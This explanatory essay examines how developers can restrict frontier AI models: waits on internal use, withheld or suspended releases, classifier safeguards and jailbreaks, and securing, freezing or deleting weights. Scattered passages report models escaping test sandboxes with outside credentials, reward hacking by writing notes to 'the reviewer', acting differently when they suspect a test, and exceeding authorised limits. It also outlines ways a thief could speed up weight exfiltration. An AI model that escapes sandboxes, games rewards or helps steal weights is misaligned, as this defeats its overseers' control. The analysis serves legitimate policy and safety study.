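The 14-day wait that Amodei announced on 30 November limits what a model may do instead of who may use it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the wait follows the training of each model that "advances the frontier". Anthropic keeps the model out of capability research until the wait ends. Tech Trenches notes that alignment, security and safety work are exempt. As these accounts describe the rule, an employee could still use the new model to draft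 a contract on the first day.

Amodei wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, which then do the same job faster. He thinks models can't yet build their successors without human help but may be able to soon. He may lengthen the wait, and he wants the law to set a minimum of 60 to 90 days.

Suppose each generation of models needs the previous one's help and takes *t* days to build once that help is available. If the company must also wait *w* days after finishing each model before using it, the wait lengthens each cycle from *t* to *t* + *w* days, and at most 365 / (*t* + *w*) generations fit into a year.

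| Wait after each model | Generations a year if training takes 60 days | Generations a year if training takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 36.5 |
| 14 days | 4.9 | 15.2 |
| 60 days | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| 90 days | 2.4 | 3.7 |

A 14-day wait reduces the number of model generations in a given period by about a fifth if training takes 60 days, and by more than half if it takes 10. The wait therefore has a larger effect as AI speeds up development, which is when Amodei most wants to slow it down.

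The wait also limits how many generations the company can produce in a year, however fast training becomes. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, which is a very high limit, while a 60-day wait would allow six and a 90-day wait four. Six a year is about the rate that 60-day training would allow with no wait, so a 60-day rule would keep faster training from pushing the pace much beyond that.

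The formula counts generations without measuring how much better each one is. A company that could build only three models in a year might make each one a larger improvement. The formula also treats the whole wait as extra time. If Heron's developer already spends two weeks testing each model before using it for research, a 14-day wait adds no time, and a 60-day wait adds 46 days.

The time could still be useful for finding faults. Suppose Heron has a dangerous failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions, and that 50 safety researchers each run ten sessions a day. In 14 days they run 7,000 sessions and have about a 50% chance of seeing the failure at least once. After 60 days the chance is about 95%, and after 90 days about 99%. This assumes that they would recognise the failure and that their sessions resemble the research Heron will later do. On those assumptions, a 14-day wait is too short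 to find rare failures reliably, unless the company adds many more testers or automated tests.

### Whether internal use is the neglected gap

Researchers were arguing before the incidents of 2026 that internal deployment received too little attention. Stix and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that AI systems used only inside companies were the ones the research community understood least. They acknowledged that they lacked information about how companies used these systems, which was part of their complaint, so they had to argue largely from possible scenarios. METR has also warned that models can be dangerous before public deployment.

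Another argument, from Kwon and Casper's paper, is that a company's internal models help determine what its future products will be and how soon they arrive. Even someone who cares only about released products therefore has a reason to care about internal use. The paper also points out that internal systems can change continuously. A public model needs some stability because customers build on it, but engineers can retrain an internal one on company data and connect it to new systems whenever they like, so a safety test from March may reveal little about the version staff are using in May.

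According to the paper, other dangerous industries give outsiders access earlier. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies submit trial plans and results to the regulator before and during testing. The comparison supports earlier inspection but is less helpful in deciding when to inspect, because a drug trial has a fixed plan and an internal AI model may have a new set of tools every week.

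Internal deployment was receiving more attention by the end of 2026. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools, and it has let outsiders examine some of this work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes the plans of Apollo Research, which published the report by Stix and colleagues. Six of Apollo's people will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess, among other claims, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The arrangement is also voluntary and covers only one company.

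People who run models internally have a strong argument against tighter restrictions, because safety research needs access too. OpenAI found the long-running model's failures because staff were using it on real work. The company's existing tests had missed them, and it argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. If the company had kept the model in storage until it knew the model was safe, it might not have discovered the problem until it appeared in a later, more capable model.

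This is a good argument against banning all inference, and a fairly good one for letting a small group do practical work with a new model, but it doesn't justify full deployment. OpenAI discovered the failures under limited access, and the limits made it easier to stop. Wider use would reveal rare failures sooner, but the company would learn about them from actual incidents, with more of its systems exposed.

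### Work that can continue under a restriction

Much research could count as either safety work or capability work. For example, OpenAI made its long-running model safer by training it to remember its instructions for longer, so that it stopped losing track of what users had forbidden. The same training presumably makes a model better at the long projects customers pay for. If Anthropic wanted a new model's help with such training during the 14 days, managers could reasonably disagree about whether to approve the request as alignment research or refuse it as capability research.

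Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic draws this line for itself. It compares the 14-day rule to the written instructions its author gives his coding agents, one of which twice ignored a rule in capital letters, and argues that only restrictions built into software are dependable. The comparison is a little unfair, since employees can exercise judgement and lose their jobs. But the difference it identifies between kinds of restriction is real. Software can easily refuse to run Heron for anyone outside a list of fifty people, though it can't so easily tell whether someone on the list is asking Heron to debug a training program for the sake of safety or speed.

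An outside evaluator could review a sample of these decisions, but would need to see the research itself, which companies are reluctant to show. thezvi observes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Companies presumably most want to protect research on making models more capable, so the exemption is hardest to check for the research where a mistake would matter most.

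A ban on "internal deployment" in OpenAI's sense would also leave some testing untouched, because OpenAI's research stage includes some use of models in sandboxes. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

A test can also produce the research that a restriction is meant to hold back. OpenAI gave its long-running model a public benchmark called the NanoGPT speedrun, in which competitors try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model achieved a significant improvement by devising a new schedule for shrinking the weight updates towards the end of training. Other participants used the method as soon as it became public, and six successive record-breaking entries cited it. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which an outside company was testing on the same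 benchmark. The method might not help with a frontier model, which is vastly larger, but a rule that exempted all testing would have allowed the research that produced it.

To close this gap, a company could let evaluators keep the scores but forbid anyone from using the model's solutions in other research. That rule would be awkward to enforce because the people who read the results may also design the next training run.

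The simplest way around a wait is to keep using an older model. Anthropic's rule applies to a new model, so the previous one can continue capability research throughout the 14 days. Suppose the new Heron does this research twice as fast as the old one. In 14 days the old model does what the new one would have done in seven, so the real delay is seven days. If the new model is only 10% faster, the real delay is little more than a day.

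With a longer wait and faster research, the older model could build the new model's successor before the wait ended. If the new Heron would need 10 days to build its successor, the old one, at half the speed, would need 20. Under a 90-day wait, the company could have the successor 70 days before it was allowed to use the new Heron for that work. The formula's limit of 3.7 generations a year would then no longer hold, because it applies only if the newest model is the only one that can build the next. The real figures would differ, since training also needs computing time that a cleverer assistant can't always shorten. A smaller model distilled from the new Heron might also be exempt from the rule, if the company decided that it didn't advance the frontier.

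## Withholding or withdrawing a release

Restricting Heron's use inside the company doesn't affect customers. The developer decides separately who else may use the model, and "not releasing" it can mean several things:

| Act | What outsiders can do | What the developer can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Shelve the model, with no release date | Nothing | Time lost against rivals |
| Delay it until a date or condition | Nothing yet | Time lost against rivals |
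| Limit it to selected users | Chosen organisations use it | Whatever those organisations have already learnt or made |
| Release it with some abilities blocked | Everyone uses it for permitted tasks | Harmful answers that got past the blocks |
| Withdraw it after launch | Nothing from then on | Answers and code delivered before the withdrawal |

The developer can reverse any of these decisions later, provided that it still controls the weights.

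### Cutting off access

When customers use Heron through the company's servers, the company processes every request, so its engineers can refuse requests from one account, one country or everybody, and start accepting them again later. If cloud companies also sell access, they have to switch it off as well.

A cautious developer can widen access to a model in stages and reverse each stage, but it can't undo publishing the weights. It can take down its download page, but anyone who already has the files can still run them, copy them and post them elsewhere. It can cancel the licence, but that stops only people who choose to comply. If it finds a fault and issues a corrected version, users decide whether to install it. Filters that check requests on the company's servers don't come with the files, and users can train away the refusals built into the weights.

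Cutting off server access also has limits, because it prevents new outputs but does not recover what Heron has already produced. Customers keep any code or lists of software flaws they obtained, and someone who has collected enough answers can use them to train another model, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has reported large-scale attempts to distill Claude, and warned that distilling a very capable model could spread its abilities without appropriate safeguards.

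### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations. According to Financial Express' *What is Claude Fable 5?*, about 40 organisations that maintain critical computer infrastructure received it first. Anthropic considered the model too risky to release to everyone because it could help hackers break into networks. Anthropic wanted these organisations to find and repair their own weaknesses before criminals could exploit them.

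Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that the programme, called Project Glasswing, expanded in early June from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries. Anthropic had set no date for going further, but it hoped to give all its users abilities of this level once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

On 9 June, Anthropic decided that its safeguards were good enough and launched a newer model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, a successor to the withheld Preview, went to the general public with strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, replaced the Preview for the Glasswing partners. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to the Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases, at less than half the price. Withholding the Preview had slowed the spread of these abilities,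 but Anthropic had kept developing them.

In an October post quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. Staff first had access to Mythos on 24 February, 15 weeks before the launch of Fable 5, and the model was in limited release for the last nine of those weeks. Testing would presumably have taken some of the earlier weeks in any case, so the delay was probably shorter than the full 15 weeks.

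Limiting access also hinders defenders. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability held by only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry". He argued that defenders could work as fast as attackers if everyone could use such a model to check their own code. Fable 5 only partly addressed his complaint, because Anthropic blocked many of the cybersecurity tasks defenders would want it to do.

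### Releasing Fable 5 with some abilities blocked

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. The main difference is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check Fable's conversations for signs of misuse. At launch, if a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt at distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was told. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. According to Anthropic, Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos in the rest.

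Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to stop many harmless requests. Requests that were probably innocent but resembled dangerous ones went to Opus 4.8, so that a user who got slightly past the classifiers would still be some way from getting anything harmful. As a result, programmers and biologists sometimes got a weaker model for ordinary work.

Blocking an ability doesn't remove it from the model, so a user who finds a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards, can reach some of what the classifiers block. More than 1,000 hours of testing in an outside bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent such attacks completely, and it aims to make them slow and expensive enough to catch. It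 keeps records of all use of these models for 30 days to help catch them.

The company can also loosen the blocks later. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the November version, Fable 5.2, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean the classifiers had become better at recognising harmless requests. If Anthropic were wrong, the public would have gained access to dangerous abilities without any new model or new group of customers.

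Users need to know about the blocks as well. The day after the launch, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had retreated from some undisclosed limits after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". A hidden limit is awkward even when there is a good reason for it, because users can't tell an answer the company has weakened from the best the model can do.

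### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order required the company to cut off access for foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

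The Department of Commerce cited national security concerns about possible jailbreaks, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. The order also cut off access for Anthropic's own foreign employees, so a measure aimed at access to a product can also affect people inside the company.

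Anthropic disputed that the discovery was serious. Its tests showed that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of the exploit. If those results are right, attackers could still get the same help from other models after Fable 5 was suspended.

But Anthropic was judging its own product, and its results cover only what the Amazon researchers happened to extract. A method that gets past the safeguards once might also unlock something worse, and the government had to act before anyone had checked. After about two weeks of reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, Anthropic concluded that the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models. That was a reason to restore access, but it doesn't prove that the initial caution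 was unreasonable.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Even a 1% failure rate could matter if someone keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). But repeated attempts may fail for the same reason, and they give the company more chances to notice the user. Anthropic also expects the answers that slip through to lack the detail an attacker needs. The new classifier interrupts harmless coding work more often, so Fable 5 came back slightly less useful.

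The government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of US organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first because the government could approve a short list of users more easily than access for everyone.

If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the order could have stopped further downloads from its site, but anyone who had downloaded them in the first three days could have kept using the model.

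The dispute also revealed that nobody had an agreed standard for deciding when a jailbreak justified withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work is needed to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first point. For the most severe jailbreaks, the company promises to begin "preliminary mitigations" immediately. These could be a new classifier or a suspension, so the proposal doesn't specify when a model must be withdrawn.

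### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October release, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters on 28 September. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview mainly because of what customers might do with it. OpenAI was reportedly concerned about its model's own behaviour, which shelving the release does not prevent inside the company.

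OpenAI reportedly kept the base model, which is the result of pre-training, for further training and soon afterwards released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Developers can produce several finished models from one base. Keeping the base makes sense if the fault came from post-training, because the company can repeat that stage without paying for pre-training again. But OpenAI had then shelved only one version and could still release another made from the same base.

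Anthropic's figures suggest that behaviour of this kind can change a great deal between versions. The company put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

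Some of that improvement may not be real, because the 5.2 models expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. A company that retrains a shelved model and sees its test results improve faces the same doubt when deciding whether to release it.

### Anthropic's pause on general releases

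Amodei's essay of 30 November disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, a separate step from the delay to pre-training. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the pause was meant to let Anthropic's safety and security measures keep up with development. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier, on 9 November.

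Mythos 5.2 was never a general release, because organisations have to apply for direct access to it. Fable 5.2 was a general release by any ordinary meaning of the term, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes it as available to all users.

The pause may have begun after 9 November. A Reuters report in The Business Times says Anthropic had "recently paused" these releases but gives no starting date. Alternatively, Anthropic may not count Fable 5.2 as a new frontier model, because its announcement describes the release as an upgrade. Or the pause may apply only to models newer than Fable 5.2. Tech Trenches interprets it that way, describing a hold on the general release of some newer models until the classifiers that detect misuse improve.

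The last explanation fits best. According to Scripps News, Amodei wrote that setbacks in launching models internally and commercially had caused "costly delays". That would be odd if the pause had only just begun and no finished model was waiting to be launched. Outsiders can't be sure unless Anthropic names the models or at least gives the date of the pause.

A pause that exempted upgrades would have a large gap. Mozilla, which uses Claude models to find flaws in its Firefox browser, told Help Net Security that its scanning campaign with Mythos 5.2 scored roughly twice as high on measures of vulnerability discovery as the campaign with the model's predecessor. An upgrade can therefore greatly increase a dangerous ability, although Fable's classifiers are meant to keep this increase from the public.

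On any of these readings, customers kept the models they already had. Fable 5.2 remained on sale, and a pause on general releases doesn't stop Anthropic from giving a new model to selected partners.

### How a withheld ability can still reach outsiders

A developer can give many people access to a model through a limited release without breaking a promise that covers only general release. If Heron's developer admits 200 organisations and each gives 25 employees access, 5,000 people can use the model. Whether that breaks a promise not to "deploy" Heron depends on how the company uses the word. At the June launch, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 would be "deployed" through Project Glasswing, so it was using the word to include a limited release. Its November pause refers to general release. The export controls avoided the problem because they applied to foreign nationals' access to both the limited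 model and the public one.

The number of vetted partners can also understate how many organisations use a model in limited release. Help Net Security reports that Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities, even if they haven't joined the verification programme for cybersecurity work. The product limits what these customers can do with the model, which may be enough protection, but a rule based on the number of vetted organisations would miss them.

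A related model can have the same abilities as the one withheld. An order that withdrew only Mythos 5 would leave Fable 5 on sale, and only Fable 5's safeguards would keep the public from using the abilities the order was meant to withhold. Detecting this overlap requires testing every related model, including versions without safeguards. If GPT-6.1 Sol matched the shelved Astra at finding software flaws, for example, shelving Astra would have done little to prevent cyberattacks. It could still have been worthwhile if Astra, unlike Sol, didn't keep to its instructions.

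A competitor may also release an equivalent model. If Amodei is right about how close the leading US companies are, a company that withholds a model on its own can probably delay the spread of its capabilities by only months. In June, the US government asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of its GPT-5.6 models too. OpenAI complied but warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit. Requests like this can keep one American company from immediately supplying what another has withheld, but they don't bind foreign developers. Critics of the Fable 5 suspension argued that it had given Chinese developers valuable time to catch up.

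Those months are still useful if defenders spend them repairing software, as Project Glasswing intended. Mozilla's engineers say each generation of Claude models has left fewer and subtler bugs to find in Firefox. An attacker who gets an equivalent model later will find the browser harder to break into than it would have been in April. But a stronger model can still find bugs that an earlier one missed. Anthropic says an unnamed security firm reported that every other frontier model it tested missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Software that defenders checked with an older model may therefore need checking again before a newer one reaches the public.

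## Securing, freezing or deleting trained weights

A company that stops a training run, bans internal use and withholds a release still has the weights on its disks. For Heron's developer, that would be a 2 TB file of working weights. The company can guard the file more closely, take it offline, or freeze it so that nobody may run or train the model. It can also go back to an earlier checkpoint and continue from there, or delete the weights.

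### RAND's five security levels

Weights are worth stealing because they hold the result of all the data, computing time and research that went into a model. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, a non-profit research organisation, points out that a thief who has the weights needs only computers to run the model on and its architecture, meaning the way its parts fit together. The thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

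RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords and bribing staff to armed break-ins. They then defined five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
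| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence agencies and state-backed groups, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. At SL2, the company keeps weights only on servers and tracks the copies across its network. At SL3, staff reach the weights through software that makes copying hard, and sensitive access needs more than one person's approval. At SL4, the company isolates the storage and uses hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

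SL4 and SL5 differ mostly in how badly the attacker wants the weights. RAND expects an SL4 system to withstand most operations of the kind a leading state can carry out more than 100 times a year. SL5 is meant to defend against a state that has made these particular weights a priority, and a model dangerous enough to halt might well attract that much effort.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out requirements for the highest security level, starting with those that take years to plan, such as constructing facilities and buying hardware. If a developer discovers halfway through a training run that Heron needs SL5, it can't reach that level during a pause of a few weeks unless it began preparing years earlier. Otherwise, it has to rely on weaker protection until the new facilities and equipment are ready.

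The levels also depend on judgement, and RAND's experts agreed much more closely about the capabilities of amateurs and criminals than about those of states. RAND warns that its estimates may be too low, because the public never hears of most attacks by the best-resourced states.

A company can't protect copies of the weights that it has lost track of, so if Heron's developer wants to secure the model quickly, it has to start by finding them all. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected companies to move them into data centres.

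### Limiting how fast data can leave

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes several such measures in use. The company applied ASL-3, a set of safeguards from its safety framework, when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it had established whether the model needed them. Any employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time. The permission expires automatically, so a thief who takes over one account is less likely to reach the weights.

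Anthropic also limited the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which it considered a more experimental measure. The limit works because weights are so large. A 2 TB file contains 16 trillion bits, so a connection that carries one billion bits a second (1 gigabit) needs 16,000 seconds to send it, or about 4.4 hours. At 10 megabits a second, the same transfer takes a hundred times as long:

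| What the thief copies | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights, 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| Full training checkpoint, 14 TB | 31 hours | 130 days |
| Working weights squeezed to a quarter, 0.5 TB | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |

At the slower speed, a security team has more than two weeks to notice the theft. The model's ordinary text output can still get through, because ten megabits a second is enough for roughly 200,000 English words a second. Images and large data sets would need more bandwidth.

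The last row shows how a thief could shorten the wait. Rounding each weight from two bytes to half a byte cuts the file to a quarter of its size, though it usually makes the model somewhat worse. A thief could also send pieces of the file by several routes at once, so the company has to limit the total that leaves the cluster. The limit only slows the transfer, so someone still has to detect it. Anthropic called its first limits preliminary and expected to tighten them until it would be very difficult to steal the weights undetected.

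Anthropic did not design ASL-3 to stop either states that specifically target the company or "sophisticated" insiders, whom it defined as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insider threats, so ASL-3 offers less protection than SL3 against the employees best placed to steal the weights.

Cloud providers are another weak point. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights can be no safer than the companies whose computers hold them, and that Anthropic was probably vulnerable to corporate spies at those companies. If a cloud provider also has a copy of Heron, the developer cannot fully secure the weights by locking down only its own machines.

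According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a further security effort that began in April 2026 reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights. The company also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. With a default block, stolen data can leave only by routes that someone has allowed, unless the thief finds a flaw in the block, whereas a rate limit lets data leave slowly by any open route. By November, Anthropic had also built the highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models that Mathur reported.

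This work led Anthropic to move about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. So a security effort can halt other work while authorised staff keep using the model.

OpenAI's new security requirements for Astra in August also included stronger weight protection and encryption, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

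### Taking the weights offline

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which aren't connected to any other network. Staff on such a network could still run the model, but customers couldn't reach it, so this suits a model the company has withheld. If nobody needs to run Heron, engineers can copy the weights to a drive, lock it in a vault and wipe the servers.

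A remote hacker can't reach a disconnected drive, but a visitor could carry it out of the building, and limits on outgoing data wouldn't slow them down. RAND's list of attacks includes getting into air-gapped networks, and its examples of severe breaches include Iran's nuclear programme. The company should therefore encrypt the drive and keep the key somewhere else.

### Freezing the weights and dividing the key

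The company could freeze Heron by removing everyone's permission to run or train it, but an administrator could restore the permissions in minutes. To make the freeze harder to reverse, engineers could encrypt the weights, erase every unencrypted copy and divide the key among several people, so that no one person could decrypt the model.

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key. The simplest version uses a straight line. Suppose the key is the number 42. Engineers pick a slope at random, say 10, and draw a line that starts at height 42 and rises by 10 with each step. Three people receive one point each: height 52 at step one, 62 at step two and 72 at step three. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and follow it back to the start to find 42. One person can't do this, because a line through a single point could start at any height.

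If the engineers use a curve that takes three points to determine, then three people are needed to recover the key. They can require more people by using a curve that takes more points. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that a group that is too small learns nothing about the key.

Who can reverse the freeze depends on how the company distributes the key's shares and how many are needed to recover it. If any three of five shares are enough and executives hold three, they can unfreeze Heron whenever they like. If instead recovery takes four of six shares, and the company and a group of outside trustees hold three each, neither side can recover the key without the other. But losing any three shares would then make the weights permanently unreadable. If each holder had an independent 10% chance of losing a share over the years, the chance of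 losing at least three would be about 1.6%.

Dividing the key leaves other ways around the freeze. The engineer who created the key may have kept a copy, or may have overlooked an unencrypted checkpoint. If the trustees agree to a safety test, they have to combine their parts of the key, and someone could copy it then. The company can also still use its data and code to train another Heron without asking the trustees.

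### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

If only the latest part of a model's training has gone wrong, the company can roll back to an earlier checkpoint, discarding what the model has learnt since, and continue training from there. Anthropic did this in February 2026 during the RL training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to win a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic took these as signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task properly. It went back three days, to a checkpoint from before the model had learnt the behaviour, and changed the training environments so that the model wouldn't learn it again.

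A rollback loses little work only if someone notices the problem early. Anthropic didn't detect reward hacking in an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in its training. If a fault enters Heron's 60-day run on day 10 and nobody notices until day 50, rolling back means repeating 40 days of work, and the company's managers may prefer to patch the faulty model.

The company also needs a checkpoint from before day 10. Keeping all 1,440 hourly checkpoints, at 14 TB each, would take about 20,000 TB, so engineers might keep only some of them. The faulty version stays on disk after the rollback, and people can still run it until someone deletes it.

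### What deletion leaves behind

On many disks, deleting a file only removes its entry from an index, and the data stays until something overwrites it. To delete Heron properly, the company has to erase the data itself, along with backups, checkpoints and any copies that testers or cloud providers hold. If every copy is encrypted with the same key, engineers can make all the copies unreadable by destroying the key instead. This fails if anyone has kept an unencrypted copy, which outsiders would find hard to rule out.

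Deleting Heron doesn't delete the models made from it, because they are separate files. A smaller model distilled from Heron may keep some of its dangerous abilities, and competitors may have made such models without permission. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic said the Chinese company Z.ai had tried to distil Claude's capabilities while developing GLM-5.3. Anthropic said in October 2026 that new safeguards had cut the data lost to such attacks by about 90% to 99%, but the safeguards can't recover data that attackers had already taken.

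Anthropic thinks unauthorised distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it. If that is right, rivals' distilled copies would preserve only some of a model's capabilities after its developer deleted the weights.

The training data and the method also survive if a company deletes the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that the know-how behind a model is spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads. Someone can pass on parts of it in a short conversation. If a company deleted its training code too, its researchers would still know how they wrote it.

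A thief who fails to get the weights needs data, computing power and methods to build an equivalent, which RAND regards as a serious obstacle. The company that deleted Heron already has all three, so it could retrain the model for the price of one run and skip the experiments that failed the first time.

### How falling costs weaken deletion

Recreating the model also gets cheaper every year. Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that the cost of reaching a given quality of model was falling roughly fourfold a year. Suppose Heron cost $1 billion to train. The table shows what an equally capable model would cost later, at that rate and at a slower one:

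| Years after deletion | Cost falls fourfold a year | Cost halves each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $250 million | $500 million |
| 3 | $16 million | $125 million |
| 5 | $1 million | $31 million |

Amodei's figure is one executive's estimate from early 2025, and the rate may have changed since. Even in the slower column, a model that only a handful of companies could afford at first is one that many could afford after five years. The new model could do the same damage as Heron, though it wouldn't be identical.

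Deleting weights delays others from obtaining the model's capabilities, and the delay is longest when the weights are new and hard to reproduce. After enough years, a criminal group might find it easier to train an equivalent model than to steal the original from a vault.

### Deletion orders from the Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to delete models, though its complaints concerned the handling of people's data and the use of facial recognition. An early example is its 2021 order against Everalbum, maker of the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. The order gave the company 90 days to delete any models or algorithms it had developed even partly with biometric information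 from the app's users. Everalbum also had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, confirming that it had complied.

A 2022 settlement applied the same remedy to WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for children. The FTC alleged that they had collected children's personal information without proper parental consent. The companies agreed to delete the information, destroy any models or algorithms derived from it and pay a $1.5 million penalty.

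The FTC went further in its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, announced in December 2023. Rite Aid had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that the system had wrongly flagged customers. The company had to delete the images and any models or algorithms derived from them, and direct third parties to do the same.

These orders identify models by the data used to build them, so they cover descendants that an order naming a single file would miss. Similar wording in an order about Heron might cover every model trained even partly on Heron's output, perhaps including Heron 2. But an order meant to remove a dangerous ability would also need another test, since someone could build a model with the same ability from different data. The sworn statement gives executives a strong reason to tell the truth, but they would make the same statement if their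 search had unknowingly missed a backup.

### Whether to delete or keep a dangerous model

Nobody can steal deleted weights, and no future management can start using them again. A frozen model needs guarding for as long as it is dangerous, and attackers may keep getting better. If the chance of theft were 2% a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 10% over five years and 33% over twenty. A theft in the later years would matter less if equivalent models had become cheap to build by then, so most of the benefit of deletion comes from acting early.

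Unfortunately, that is also when researchers most need the weights. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, Anthropic began rerunning them in altered versions of the tests and examining their internal activity to find out whether they had knowingly ignored signs that the systems were real. It could not have done this if it had deleted the models when it discovered the incidents. An outside investigator might want the same evidence, and a company that deletes a model straight after an accident could be destroying proof of its own negligence.

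Researchers also use older weights for comparison. In a separate experiment, Anthropic trained a model in environments that let it cheat, then put it through simulations based partly on recent security incidents. The model became willing to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other systems. Anthropic ran the same simulations on the model's weights from before this training. That earlier version misbehaved less, so Anthropic could attribute the change to the training.

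A company can get much of the benefit of both keeping and deleting a model by freezing it, letting a small team study it offline, and then deleting it. Deletion makes sense as the last step because it's the only one the company can't undo. The study would need a fixed end date, because researchers can nearly always think of another experiment, and the weights could be stolen in the meantime.

### Anthropic's promise to preserve weights

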